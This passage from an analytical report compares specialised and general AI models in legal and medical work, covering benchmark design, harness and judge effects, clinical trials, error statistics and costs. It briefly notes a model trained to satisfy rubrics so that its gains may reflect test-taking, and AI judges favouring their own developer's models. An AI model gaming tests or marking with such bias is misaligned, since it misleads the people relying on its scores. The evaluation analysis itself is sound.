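Harvey built its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) to test this kind of work. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Harvey wrote them by splitting real matters handled by practising lawyers into the jobs that a junior lawyer would do. As in Tenet's training tasks, the client's files include some irrelevant documents, and the model has to produce a piece of work such as a memo or a marked-up contract.

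One task involves the fictional $458 million sale of a software company. Some contracts let the other party cancel or change the terms if the company gets a new owner, and the partner wants to know which ones put the deal at risk. The folder contains eight important contracts along with annual reports and other papers. The model has to work out which files matter, read them together and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

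Harvey planted nine legal issues in these documents and wrote 57 criteria to cover them. Each issue has several criteria, covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. Some criteria test simple points, such as whether the model notices that an exclusive licence would stop being exclusive after the sale. Others require the model to add up the financial exposure or reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently.

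#### The all-pass rate

The main LAB score is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because one of the two it misses could change the price of the deal.

This standard makes scores fall quickly. Suppose a task has 50 criteria and a model has a 97% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting them all is

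0.97<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.22

The model would get 97% of the details right and pass 22% of the tasks. If it got 99% right, it would pass about 61%, and at 95% only 8%. Shorter rubrics are easier to pass in full. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, which tests research into American law, also uses all-pass marking, but its rubrics average about nine items. The leading model passes 56% of its questions. All-pass rates from tests with different rubric lengths therefore aren't comparable.

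Real failures aren't independent, however. A model that overlooks one contract may fail six criteria on that task but meet every criterion on another. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a version of LAB run by another independent testing company, Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria. If its mistakes had fallen at random across rubrics of 55 criteria, it would have passed about 13% of the tasks, but it passed 27%.

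All-pass marking, which fails an answer if it misses any criterion, suits a law firm that wants to send out a model's work without checking it. It is too strict for a firm whose partners check every draft, because leaving a deadline out of a table counts as much as failing to notice that the deal could collapse. Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model misses no more than one or two criteria, which would be more useful to such a firm.

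### How far the score depends on the set-up

Fireworks AI reports that Kimi K3 passed 10.8% of LAB tasks, while Moonshot AI reports 26.7% on its product site (Kimi, 2026). On a private set of 120 tasks, that is the difference between 13 passes and 32, which is too large to be due to chance.

The lower figure comes from Vals AI, which used Harvey's harness. This gives the model tools for searching and editing files, plus ready-made instructions for producing Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. Artificial Analysis produced the higher figure with its own harness (*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026). That harness gave the model a simple tool for running code and no document instructions, and it failed any work saved under the wrong filename. The two companies also used different judges.

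| Tester | Harness | Judge | Kimi K3's all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, first version | Harvey's | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged | 10.8% |
| Vals AI, October 2026 | Harvey's, with repairs | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged | 12.9% |
| Artificial Analysis, first version | Its own | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.7% |

Surprisingly, Kimi K3 did better with fewer tools and a stricter rule on filenames. This may be because Artificial Analysis let the model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of space, while the task failed under Harvey's harness. But when Vals AI added a similar feature in October, and Harvey removed some faulty criteria at about the same time, the score rose by only two points. A more lenient judge may therefore explain much of the gap, though nobody has published a test that changes only the judge.

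The evidence is better for the effect of the harness alone. APEX Agents, from the American company Mercor, includes a set of tasks for corporate lawyers. Harvey kept Mercor's judge but replaced the harness, and Kimi K3's score rose from 58.8% to 67.5%. Claude Fable 5 gained 7.7 points from the same change, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 4.2. Changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two models, so a ministry should test the harness it intends to use along with the model.

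Scoring rules also affect how models rank. Version 1.1 of Artificial Analysis' LAB test gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. According to the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets 96.0% of the criteria but averages 1.68 such hallucinations per task, so its final score is 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra meets fewer criteria, 93.8%, but scores 15.0% because it averages only 0.06 material hallucinations per task. A lawyer would probably prefer GPT-6.2 Astra, but a rubric that counted only the criteria met would rank it below Muse Spark.

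### Models as markers

LAB's public tasks have more than 75,000 marking criteria. A lawyer who spent one minute on each would need more than 1,250 hours to mark one model's work, so testers use another model to do the marking.

AI judges tend to be lenient. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 models assess feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty school programming exercises. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. This leniency also hides differences between models. With rates of exactly 96% and 25%, a model that met 90% of a rubric's criteria would appear to meet 94%, and one that met 70% would appear to meet 90%, so a 20-point gap would shrink to four. AI judges probably do better on legal work, because a LAB criterion names the fact to look for, but a tester should have lawyers check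 a sample of their judgments before trusting them.

A judge may also give higher marks to answers from its own developer's models. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) averaged marks from different model families to limit this. Artificial Analysis now uses three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and found minimal favouritism. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement between lawyers, because the judges were trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. Lawyers can also reasonably disagree about which of two memos is better, and a rubric reflects its writer's view.

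Warner and colleagues noticed that newer judge models could correct poor reference answers, which they called both a benefit and an issue. A patient would want the correction, but the score then depends partly on the judge's own medical knowledge. The choice of judge also changes over time. Artificial Analysis marks HealthBench with GPT-4.1, while Warner and colleagues replaced it with the cheaper GPT-5 mini, so a model's scores from the two may differ even if its answers are identical.

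In LAB's hallucination check, one model lists statements that seem to conflict with the client's documents or have no basis in them. A second model checks each listed statement against the same documents and removes those flagged on weak grounds. The check doesn't cover citations of statutes or judgments, so a memo citing an invented court case could keep full marks unless the error happened to make it fail a criterion. Invented cases are among the mistakes that courts worry about most.

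### Questions that leak into training

MedQA and LegalBench have been online for years, so their questions and answers are probably in developers' pretraining data. Testers call this contamination. Developers can also train on practice questions in the same style, which is legitimate but raises the score more than it raises general medical ability.

Harvey publishes most of LAB but holds back 120 tasks for official scores. A secret test can still leak if the tester sends it to a closed model, because the questions then pass through the developer's computers. For Tenet, Mercor ran Harvey's model on 100 secret legal tasks itself and didn't tell Harvey the tasks or the score on each one. This is a good arrangement if the developer is willing to hand over access. With an open-weight model, a ministry can run the whole test on its own machines.

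However, secrecy makes mistakes in the test harder to find. Harvey had to remove 17 criteria from its private LAB set because no model could have met them. Under all-pass marking, one impossible criterion makes the whole task impossible to pass. If the 17 criteria were in 17 different tasks, 14% of the tasks were impossible to pass. A tester can reduce this risk by having lawyers who didn't write the tasks try to complete them.

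### Trials with the public

A model that can produce the right answer may still fail to help the person asking. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they normally would and mostly searched the internet.

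Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did significantly better than the people using models at naming conditions, and about as well at choosing what to do.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read, the participant's first message left out important details. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, depending on the model. Participants often failed to pick it out, since only 34% of the suggested conditions were correct. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar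 words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without real users did not predict these failures. The researchers picked 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on them while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another model, also did better than real people, and their results varied less. Developers like Baichuan, which trains its models on simulated patients, may therefore overestimate how well their models will work with real people, though practice with simulated patients who withhold information could still help.

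The study's models date from 2024, and today's models may be better at asking follow-up questions. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully than someone reading about one. The test is still worth running, because a health service could repeat it with a new model in a few weeks and, for a chatbot aimed at the public, would learn more from it than from any exam.

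### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of Penda's AI Consult tool over nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each clinic.

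AI Consult runs in the background. When a clinician finishes typing a diagnosis, for example, the software sends the notes so far to a language model, which replies with green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician may read, or red for a warning they must acknowledge. The clinician always makes the final decision. The model was an unaltered version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, given instructions that included Kenyan guidelines. In the terms used here, AI Consult is therefore a specialised tool but not a specialised model.

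A panel of 108 doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues estimate that it prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. This implies that about a third of visits without the tool involved such an error, and a country whose doctors make fewer errors has less to gain from it.

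The reviewers saw only the notes, so the biggest improvement, a 32% fall in history-taking errors, may partly reflect clinicians writing down more of what they had already asked. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the visits, the measured fall in treatment errors was 22%, compared with 13% when doctors marked them. GPT-4.1 may have favoured decisions that a related model had recommended, and a study that relied on it alone would have overstated the benefit.

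The improvement also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as colleagues without it, whose warnings the system recorded but didn't display. Penda then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic, coached staff and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. A health service that installs a similar tool without this effort shouldn't expect the same results.

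It isn't clear that patients in the AI group got better faster. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of them and 4.3% of patients in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered, about 7,300 to 7,900 per group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, a study would need roughly 24,000 answers in each group, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. A similar trial for housing advisers would randomise the advisers and count how many tenants kept their homes. That outcome is harder to measure because it also depends on the landlord and the judge.

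### How many cases it takes to rule out rare errors

Ordinary test scores say little about mistakes that are rare but could kill someone. Suppose a model makes a serious error in a fraction p of cases. The chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testers usually ask for the largest p at which this chance is still 5%, and for large n the answer is close to

p = 3 / n

If doctors check a tool's work in 30,000 cases and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about 1 in 10,000. England has roughly 30 million GP appointments a month, so a tool used in all of them would make about 3,000 serious errors a month at that rate. GPs might notice most of these before they did any harm.

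A small audit can establish little about how often a tool gives unsafe advice. Before the main study, Penda's staff reviewed about 100 responses from an earlier version of AI Consult and found none unsafe, which is consistent with a true rate of unsafe responses as high as 3%. During the study, Penda's safety reports recorded no case in which the tool's advice directly caused harm in 20,589 visits. This supports a rate of such harm below about 1 in 6,900, but only if staff noticed and reported every case.

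The formula also assumes that the marker catches every error. If a model judge caught only a quarter of them, 30,000 cases with no detected errors would be evidence only that the error rate is below 1 in 2,500. Doctors marking the cases at ten minutes each would need 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one doctor. The cases also have to resemble those the tool will be used on, since testing it on 30,000 healthy young adults with colds would show almost nothing about how well it works for patients with weak kidneys.

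Showing that a tool makes care safer is harder still. If doctors working alone made a serious error in 2 of every 10,000 cases and the tool halved this rate, a trial would need about 235,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Few hospitals could run a trial that large before buying a tool. A national health service could collect data on enough patients after buying it, provided it introduced the tool in some regions before others and recorded errors the same way everywhere.

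### The tests a country has to write itself

Foreign testers have little reason to cover a small country's needs. Legal Research Bench covers American law, and LAB covers the work of large law firms, which seldom advise tenants facing eviction. Artificial Analysis tests general knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 languages, but Danish, Dutch and Hebrew aren't among them. Medical tests need local versions too. Penda had to stop AI Consult from recommending diagnostic tests that its clinics didn't offer, and a marker who followed American guidelines might have rewarded those recommendations.

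LEXam shows that a country can get good test material cheaply, because law faculties already write and mark exams every year. But LEXam's questions are public, so future models will probably train on them. A ministry could ask the same faculties for exams they haven't released. Exams cover only part of a lawyer's job, so the ministry would also need tasks like LAB's, such as advising a tenant based on a folder containing a tenancy agreement, a rent record and a defective notice.

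At the earlier estimate of $2,000 in lawyers' time per task, 120 tasks would cost $240,000, a small fraction of the cost of a training run like Tenet's. But a score of 20% on 120 tasks has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take 480 tasks and cost nearly $1 million.

Laws change, so the test also needs updating. Replacing perhaps a third of the tasks each year would keep it current and limit the damage if any leak. The ministry should retest its older models on each new version, because otherwise it can't tell whether a higher score means a better model or an easier test.

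## Do specialised models outperform general ones?

Specialised models usually outperform the base models they were built from, so the extra training has some effect. They do less well against the best alternative available to a hospital or law firm, which is the comparison that matters more to these buyers. Buyers also compare finished tools, whose performance depends on their documents and search software as well as the model's weights. A developer's headline figure may come from any of these three comparisons, and a model can do well in one and badly in another.

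### Specialised models and their base models

Warner and colleagues included six medical models in Medmarks. They summarised the results as a win rate, based on how often a model does better than the others across the tests. These are the win rates on the 19 tests with checkable answers, such as multiple-choice questions and dose calculations:

| Medical model | Base model | Base's win rate | Medical model's win rate |
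|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Baichuan-M2 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| AntAngelMed | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 |

The gains mostly shrink as the base model gets stronger, and the strongest base gained nothing. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern would make sense, because a strong general model has less medicine left to learn. Two of the gains are also doubtful. Another table in the same paper gives AntAngelMed and its base nearly the same score (0.489 and 0.487). Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and its base isn't, so medical training may not explain all of its gain.

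Baichuan-M3 scored 0.568 on the open-ended tests, where AI judges mark written answers, compared with 0.516 for its base model. Baichuan had trained it to satisfy rubrics, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain reflects better medical ability rather than better test-taking. It was also noticeably cheaper to run than its base model because its reasoning was shorter.

Google's own tests of MedGemma show larger gains. Sellergren and colleagues report that the 27-billion-parameter text version scored 86.2% on MedQA, compared with 74.9% for Gemma 3, and 25.7% on the harder MedXpertQA, compared with 15.7%. But MedGemma used extra computation on each question, and the paper doesn't report that Gemma 3 did. Doctors found inaccuracies in 15.4% of written answers from the smallest MedGemma and 18.5% of those from the smallest Gemma 3. The smallest MedGemma lost seven percentage points on a set of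 college biology questions, although the paper describes improvements on every benchmark.

In law, Fireworks AI reports that Harvey's Tenet passed 19.7% of LAB tasks, compared with 10.8% for Kimi K3. On 120 tasks, that is about 24 passes against 13, a difference close to the limit of what chance could produce. The test set-ups also differed slightly. Harvey ran Tenet itself, with an added tool for declaring the work finished, and took Kimi K3's score from Vals AI. After Vals AI added that tool and made other repairs, Kimi K3's score rose to 12.9%.

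In Harvey's other results, the effect of a different harness can easily be mistaken for a gain from training. On Mercor's tasks for corporate lawyers, Fireworks AI reports a rise from 58.8% to 74.0%. But Harvey's harness alone raises Kimi K3's score to 67.5%, so training accounts for only 6.5 of the 15.2 points. The gain on Redline Bench, a contract negotiation test from the legal company Crosby, is easier to attribute to training because Harvey used Crosby's standard harness. Tenet scored 55.5% and Kimi K3 scored 49.3%. On LAB Contracts, which covers the work of in-house lawyers, Tenet's two-point lead amounts to one task out of 50.

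Tenet barely improved on questions that supply all the facts. It met 36.8% of the criteria on the hard part of PRBench, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K3, which is not a significant difference. Training seems to have made the model better at long legal tasks without teaching it much law.

A separate Harvey experiment had a similar result on due diligence, the investigation of a company before a purchase. The files for one task can run to 80 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once, and no unmodified system met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey put GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, in a harness that let it hand parts of the reading to other agents, and it reached 46.1%. Training it in that harness raised the figure to 60.1%, largely because the model learned to delegate more of the reading. A national laboratory could teach this kind of skill without confidential files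 by using invented ones.

### Specialised models and frontier models

The best general models were still ahead on most of Medmarks. On the tests with checkable answers, closed American models took the first five places, led by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with a win rate of 0.663. Baichuan-M3 came eighth on those tests but third on the open-ended ones, behind GPT-5.2 (0.639) and GPT-5.1 (0.624) and ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Even the much smaller Baichuan-M2 narrowly beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the open-ended tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was one of the judges on nearly all the open-ended tests, which may have favoured GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1.

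Running an open model isn't always cheaper, either. The best open model in Medmarks, the general-purpose GLM-4.7, used more than five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 on the checkable tests. Warner and colleagues estimated that, even at $2 an hour for each chip, it cost more per question than the cheapest frontier models. A hospital might still choose it to keep patients' data on the premises.

#### Images and text

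Specialisation works best for medical images. Sellergren and colleagues compared MedGemma with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from the same company.

| Task | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert collection) | 49.9 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| Tissue samples | 71.6 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Retinal photographs | 75.3 | 20.3 | 27.7 |
| Skin photographs | 71.7 | 66.9 | 81.0 |
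| Specialist exam questions, text only | 25.7 | 15.7 | 43.1 |

The X-ray scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. The other scores are percentages of correct answers, and the last row uses MedGemma's text version. MedGemma scored clearly higher on X-rays, tissue samples and retinas. Gemini did better on skin photographs, perhaps because they look more like ordinary pictures.

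Google drew the tissue, skin and retina tests from its own collections, and MedGemma had been trained on similar images. However, it had not been trained on CheXpert images and still scored higher on that test. The comparison is also old, since Gemini 2.5 dates from 2025 and Google has since released Gemini 4, which may be much better at interpreting retinal images. For now, image analysis is the strongest case for a medical model in a country with large, well-labelled scan archives. Such a country should also consider even narrower models, since Sellergren and colleagues acknowledge that specialised tissue-image models outperform MedGemma on several tasks.

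The evidence from Europe favours large general models on text tasks. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* (Buonocore, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on previously unpublished questions from Italian medical exams. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, answering 91% correctly. Model size mattered most, and neither medical nor Italian specialisation gave any detectable advantage.

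But the specialised models in this study were mostly small. The largest Italian one had 14 billion weights, while the leading general models probably had hundreds of billions. Among models with one to five billion weights, the Italian model SeaPhi3 mini scored highest, with 57%. An Italian hospital would have been right to choose GPT-4o in 2024, but the study doesn't show what an Italian ministry would gain by specialising a large model. It also covers only models from August 2024 or earlier.

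*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with open questions about HIV care. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MedGemma 27B. MedGemma beat two medical models with 70 billion weights each, so its base model and training mattered more than its size. The medical models did not consistently beat the general ones.

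#### Legal work

When Harvey announced Tenet in August 2026, the model ranked second on LAB. Newer general models have probably passed it. In November, Vals AI tested 44 models on the repaired version of LAB, and Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.1%. The test did not include Tenet, but if Tenet kept its nine-point lead over Kimi K3, it would score about 22% and rank behind five general models.

In the same results, the French company Mistral's general-purpose Large 4 passed 15.8% of the tasks at $0.73 each, beating Kimi K3 at less than a fifth of the cost. It also beat GPT-6 Astra (7.1%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (5.0%), though this ranking depends heavily on the harness and scoring rules. Vals AI ranks GPT-6.2 Astra twelfth, while Artificial Analysis, which includes a hallucination check, ranks it above every other general model. A French law firm therefore has a domestic alternative to specialised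 models.

### Specialised tools and frontier models

The most disputed comparison concerns two products that many doctors already use. OpenEvidence is an American service that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. UpToDate Expert AI is the chatbot of UpToDate, a clinical reference work owned by the Dutch publisher Wolters Kluwer. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) reported that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all beat both products in a test using 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench conversations.

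*Nature Medicine* published a much revised version of Vishwanath's *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* on 12 June 2026, with newer models and a new test. The peer review file shows why the team added the test. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had written HealthBench, an OpenAI model had marked the answers, and an OpenAI model had won. MedQA and HealthBench are also public, so the general models might have trained on them.

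The new test used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked the hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve American doctors marked the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three of them rated each answer from one to four on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.62, GPT-5.2 3.54 and Claude Opus 4.6 3.52. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, averaged 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17.

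All twelve doctors ranked the three frontier models above both clinical tools, although they often differed by a point on individual answers. The gap is modest on a four-point scale, and the team found no significant difference in harmful content or hallucinations. OpenEvidence lost the most points on clarity, averaging 2.84. The team interpreted this as a weakness in communication more than in knowledge. The frontier models and OpenEvidence refused to answer between 1% and 3% of the questions. UpToDate refused 19%, which doesn't help doctors much but may be better than guessing.

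#### The reviewers' objections

The new test's questions had never been public, which resolved the worry about leaks. The team also replaced HealthBench's single judge with a panel of three models from different companies. The reviewer seems right that this was still somewhat circular, because the panel consisted of the same frontier models that the study was testing, and that the doctors' ratings should be the primary evidence.

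Another objection was that the researchers had typed questions to the clinical tools into a web page but reached the frontier models through a programming interface. A web page may add hidden instructions or shorten answers. The team replied that neither clinical tool offered a programming interface. The reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers, and also noted that the study ignored cost, speed and the quality of citations, which matters a great deal to a doctor who wants to check an answer before prescribing.

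A second reviewer mentioned NOHARM, a clinical safety test on which a specialised model had narrowly beaten the best general one, and the team added a discussion of it. They also withdrew their statistical comparison because it included only two clinical tools and three general models. Finally, they cut a claim that the distinction between clinical and general models might become artificial.

The questions may also have favoured the general models, because clinicians had chosen to ask them of a general chatbot. Someone who wanted a quick drug dose might have used UpToDate instead. Similarly, Adam Rodman, a doctor and researcher who had no part in the study, says in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups and a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases.

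#### The dispute after publication

OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the study, alleging "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and published the paper after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules. UpToDate criticised the study for its small sample, which others can't reproduce because the team published only some of the questions, and for lacking a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer.

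A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than general models. But OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the doctors who judged the answers, so its conflict of interest is at least as serious as the one it alleged. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, found the real clinical questions the most compelling part of the original study but thought frontier models' fluency would have improved their ratings. She also sees too little evidence that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

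The study doesn't show that medical training is useless, because a tool may have done badly due to a weak underlying model, a poor search or a short answer format, and nobody outside the two companies knows exactly how their tools work. The result still weakens the case for a health ministry to commission a national medical assistant. Both companies have far more users and experience than a new public project would, and the twelve doctors still preferred general models with web search to their tools.

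#### Legal tools

Legal tools have done somewhat better. In a comparison that Vals AI published in October 2025, ChatGPT answered legal research questions about as accurately as three specialised products, but the specialised products cited more authoritative sources. This advantage matters because lawyers have to cite judgments or statutes, and it probably comes from the products' legal databases.

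OpenAI released its own legal tool, a version of GPT-6 Astra for research and drafting, on 17 September 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users*, 2026). *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) describes it as a configuration of the general model, and Artificial Analysis notes that it has a built-in legal search index. The specialisation may therefore lie in the tool rather than the model.

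The current version, Astra for Law 6.2, leads Artificial Analysis' version of LAB with 20.8%, compared with 15.0% for GPT-6.2 Astra on its own. It costs about a dollar more per task and makes even fewer material hallucinations. This is encouraging for mid-sized economies because specialising can improve even one of the best models available. It is also worrying because the developer of that model can specialise too, and has access to the best base model.

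### How long an advantage lasts

In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights that it had trained from scratch on text that was about half financial. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT on most of the financial tasks it compared.

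Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA in May 2023 and kept its lead until November, when Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reached 90.2% with an unaltered GPT-4 and a prompting method called Medprompt. For each question, Medprompt found similar practice questions and showed them to the model with worked reasoning. It then asked the question several times with the options in a different order and took the most common answer. A year later, the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview, a newer general model, scored even higher without these techniques.

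Harvey went through the same cycle in law. It had fine-tuned a legal model before Tenet, its first model built on open weights. By mid-2025, general reasoning models were beating the earlier model on Harvey's own benchmark, and the company dropped it, according to Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat*.

Progress has since become faster. When Harvey released the first LAB results in May 2026, every frontier model completed less than 10% of the tasks (Baruo (2026), in *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*). In June, Harvey announced that legal training had raised the share of criteria met by the open-weight GLM-5.1 from 85.3% to 91.3%, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (Morano (2026), in *GLM-5.1 Trained Into Top Legal AI Model, Outperforms GPT-5.5*). By November, at least eight general models met more than 94% of the criteria in Vals AI's tests. Vals AI's scoring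 is slightly different, but GLM-5.1's lead had clearly lasted less than six months.

Moving from one Kimi base model to the next brought a larger gain than legal training, which added about nine points on Vals AI's test. On the first version of Artificial Analysis' LAB test, K3 passed 26.7% of the tasks and its predecessor, K2.6, passed none, according to Kimi. The marking is strict, so the zero may exaggerate K2.6's weakness. When Artificial Analysis launched the test, it ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 14.2%.

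A developer could also specialise a model shortly before a newer base model is released. On 24 July 2026, CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026) discussed a *Financial Times* report that a legally trained Kimi 2.6 matched frontier performance at an eleventh of the cost. Three days later, Moonshot AI released the weights of its newer model, K3.

Even a frontier developer's own specialised tool is only a few months ahead of its general models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scores 8.6% on the current Artificial Analysis test, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scores 15.0%. That gain of 6.4 percentage points is about as much as OpenAI's legal tool, Astra for Law 6.2, adds to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI can keep its legal tool ahead by moving it to each new model immediately, while a national laboratory has to wait until somebody releases better open weights.

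A government can repeat the training on a newer base model, and the second round should be cheaper. Harvey moved from a version of GLM-5.1 trained for legal work in June to Tenet, built on Kimi K3, in August. By then it had LAB-style tasks and rubrics, and a team that knew how to use them. The recurring costs are mostly for chips and engineers. A government that pays for one training run and then disbands the team will probably own an outdated model within a year.

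Training on some kinds of private knowledge may keep a specialised model ahead of general ones for longer. CMS also describes a hedge fund that trained a model on how its investment professionals work. The model reportedly made almost 30% fewer errors than frontier models, at a fourteenth of the cost. Developers of general models can't easily copy this because they never see the fund's methods. For a country, the equivalent knowledge might be how its social security tribunal assesses evidence, or how its hospitals decide which patients to transfer.

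### The cost of a correct answer

A low price per task can mislead a law firm or ministry, because it also pays for failed attempts. If each attempt costs c and passes with probability p, a correct task costs c / p on average. Tenet costs $5.92 per LAB task, according to Fireworks AI, and passes 19.7% of the time, so each correct task costs 5.92 / 0.197, or about $30. Kimi K3 costs slightly less per task, at $5.62, but $52 per correct task.

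Somebody also has to read the work to find out whether it is correct. If that review costs r, the formula becomes

cost per correct task = (c + r) / p

If each review takes a lawyer about an hour and a half and costs $200, a correct task costs about $1,045 with Tenet and $1,904 with Kimi K3. The table also includes three general models from Vals AI's November results. The two versions of the test aren't directly comparable, as Kimi K3's two rows show.

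| Model | Version of LAB | Cost per attempt | All-pass rate | Cost per correct task | With $200 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | First | $5.62 | 10.8% | $52 | $1,904 |
| Tenet | First | $5.92 | 19.7% | $30 | $1,045 |
| Kimi K3 | November 2026 | $4.14 | 12.9% | $32 | $1,580 |
| Mistral Large 4 | November 2026 | $0.73 | 15.8% | $5 | $1,268 |
| Muse Ember | November 2026 | $0.12 | 25.0% | $0.48 | $800 |
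| Gemini 4 Argon | November 2026 | $10.55 | 27.1% | $39 | $778 |

Meta's Muse Ember costs about a ninetieth as much per attempt as Gemini 4 Argon. When the cost of a lawyer's review is included, however, Argon is slightly cheaper per correct task because it passes a few more tasks. Review costs so much more than tokens that a ministry would do better to pay for the more accurate model.

The formula assumes that the firm throws failed work away and can always try again. A lawyer with one particular memo to deliver has to write it if the model fails. If that takes two days at $1,000 a day, the average cost per memo, including the attempt and the review, is

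c + r + (1 − p) × $2,000

which comes to about $1,812 with Tenet and $1,990 with Kimi K3. The lawyer working alone costs $2,000. On these assumptions Kimi K3 saves almost nothing, and Tenet saves 9%.

Most failed memos don't need rewriting from scratch, though, because the model has met most of the criteria. If a lawyer can repair one for $300, the average cost per memo falls to about $447 with Tenet and $473 with Kimi K3. Both models then save a lot of money, and the legal training adds only $26 a memo to the saving. This assumes the lawyer notices every fault, which may take more than an hour and a half.

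Repeating Tenet's training could cost about $6 million for chips and tasks, based on the earlier estimates. The owner would recover that after about 34,000 memos if each saved $178, or about 230,000 if each saved $26. The owner would have to produce that many before a new general model made the training unnecessary, which has taken a few months in 2026.

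## What national programmes have built

South Korea offers the most direct comparison of specialised and general-purpose models because its government funds both at the same time. One project funds models for medicine and biology, and a larger one funds general-purpose language models.

### South Korea's medical model

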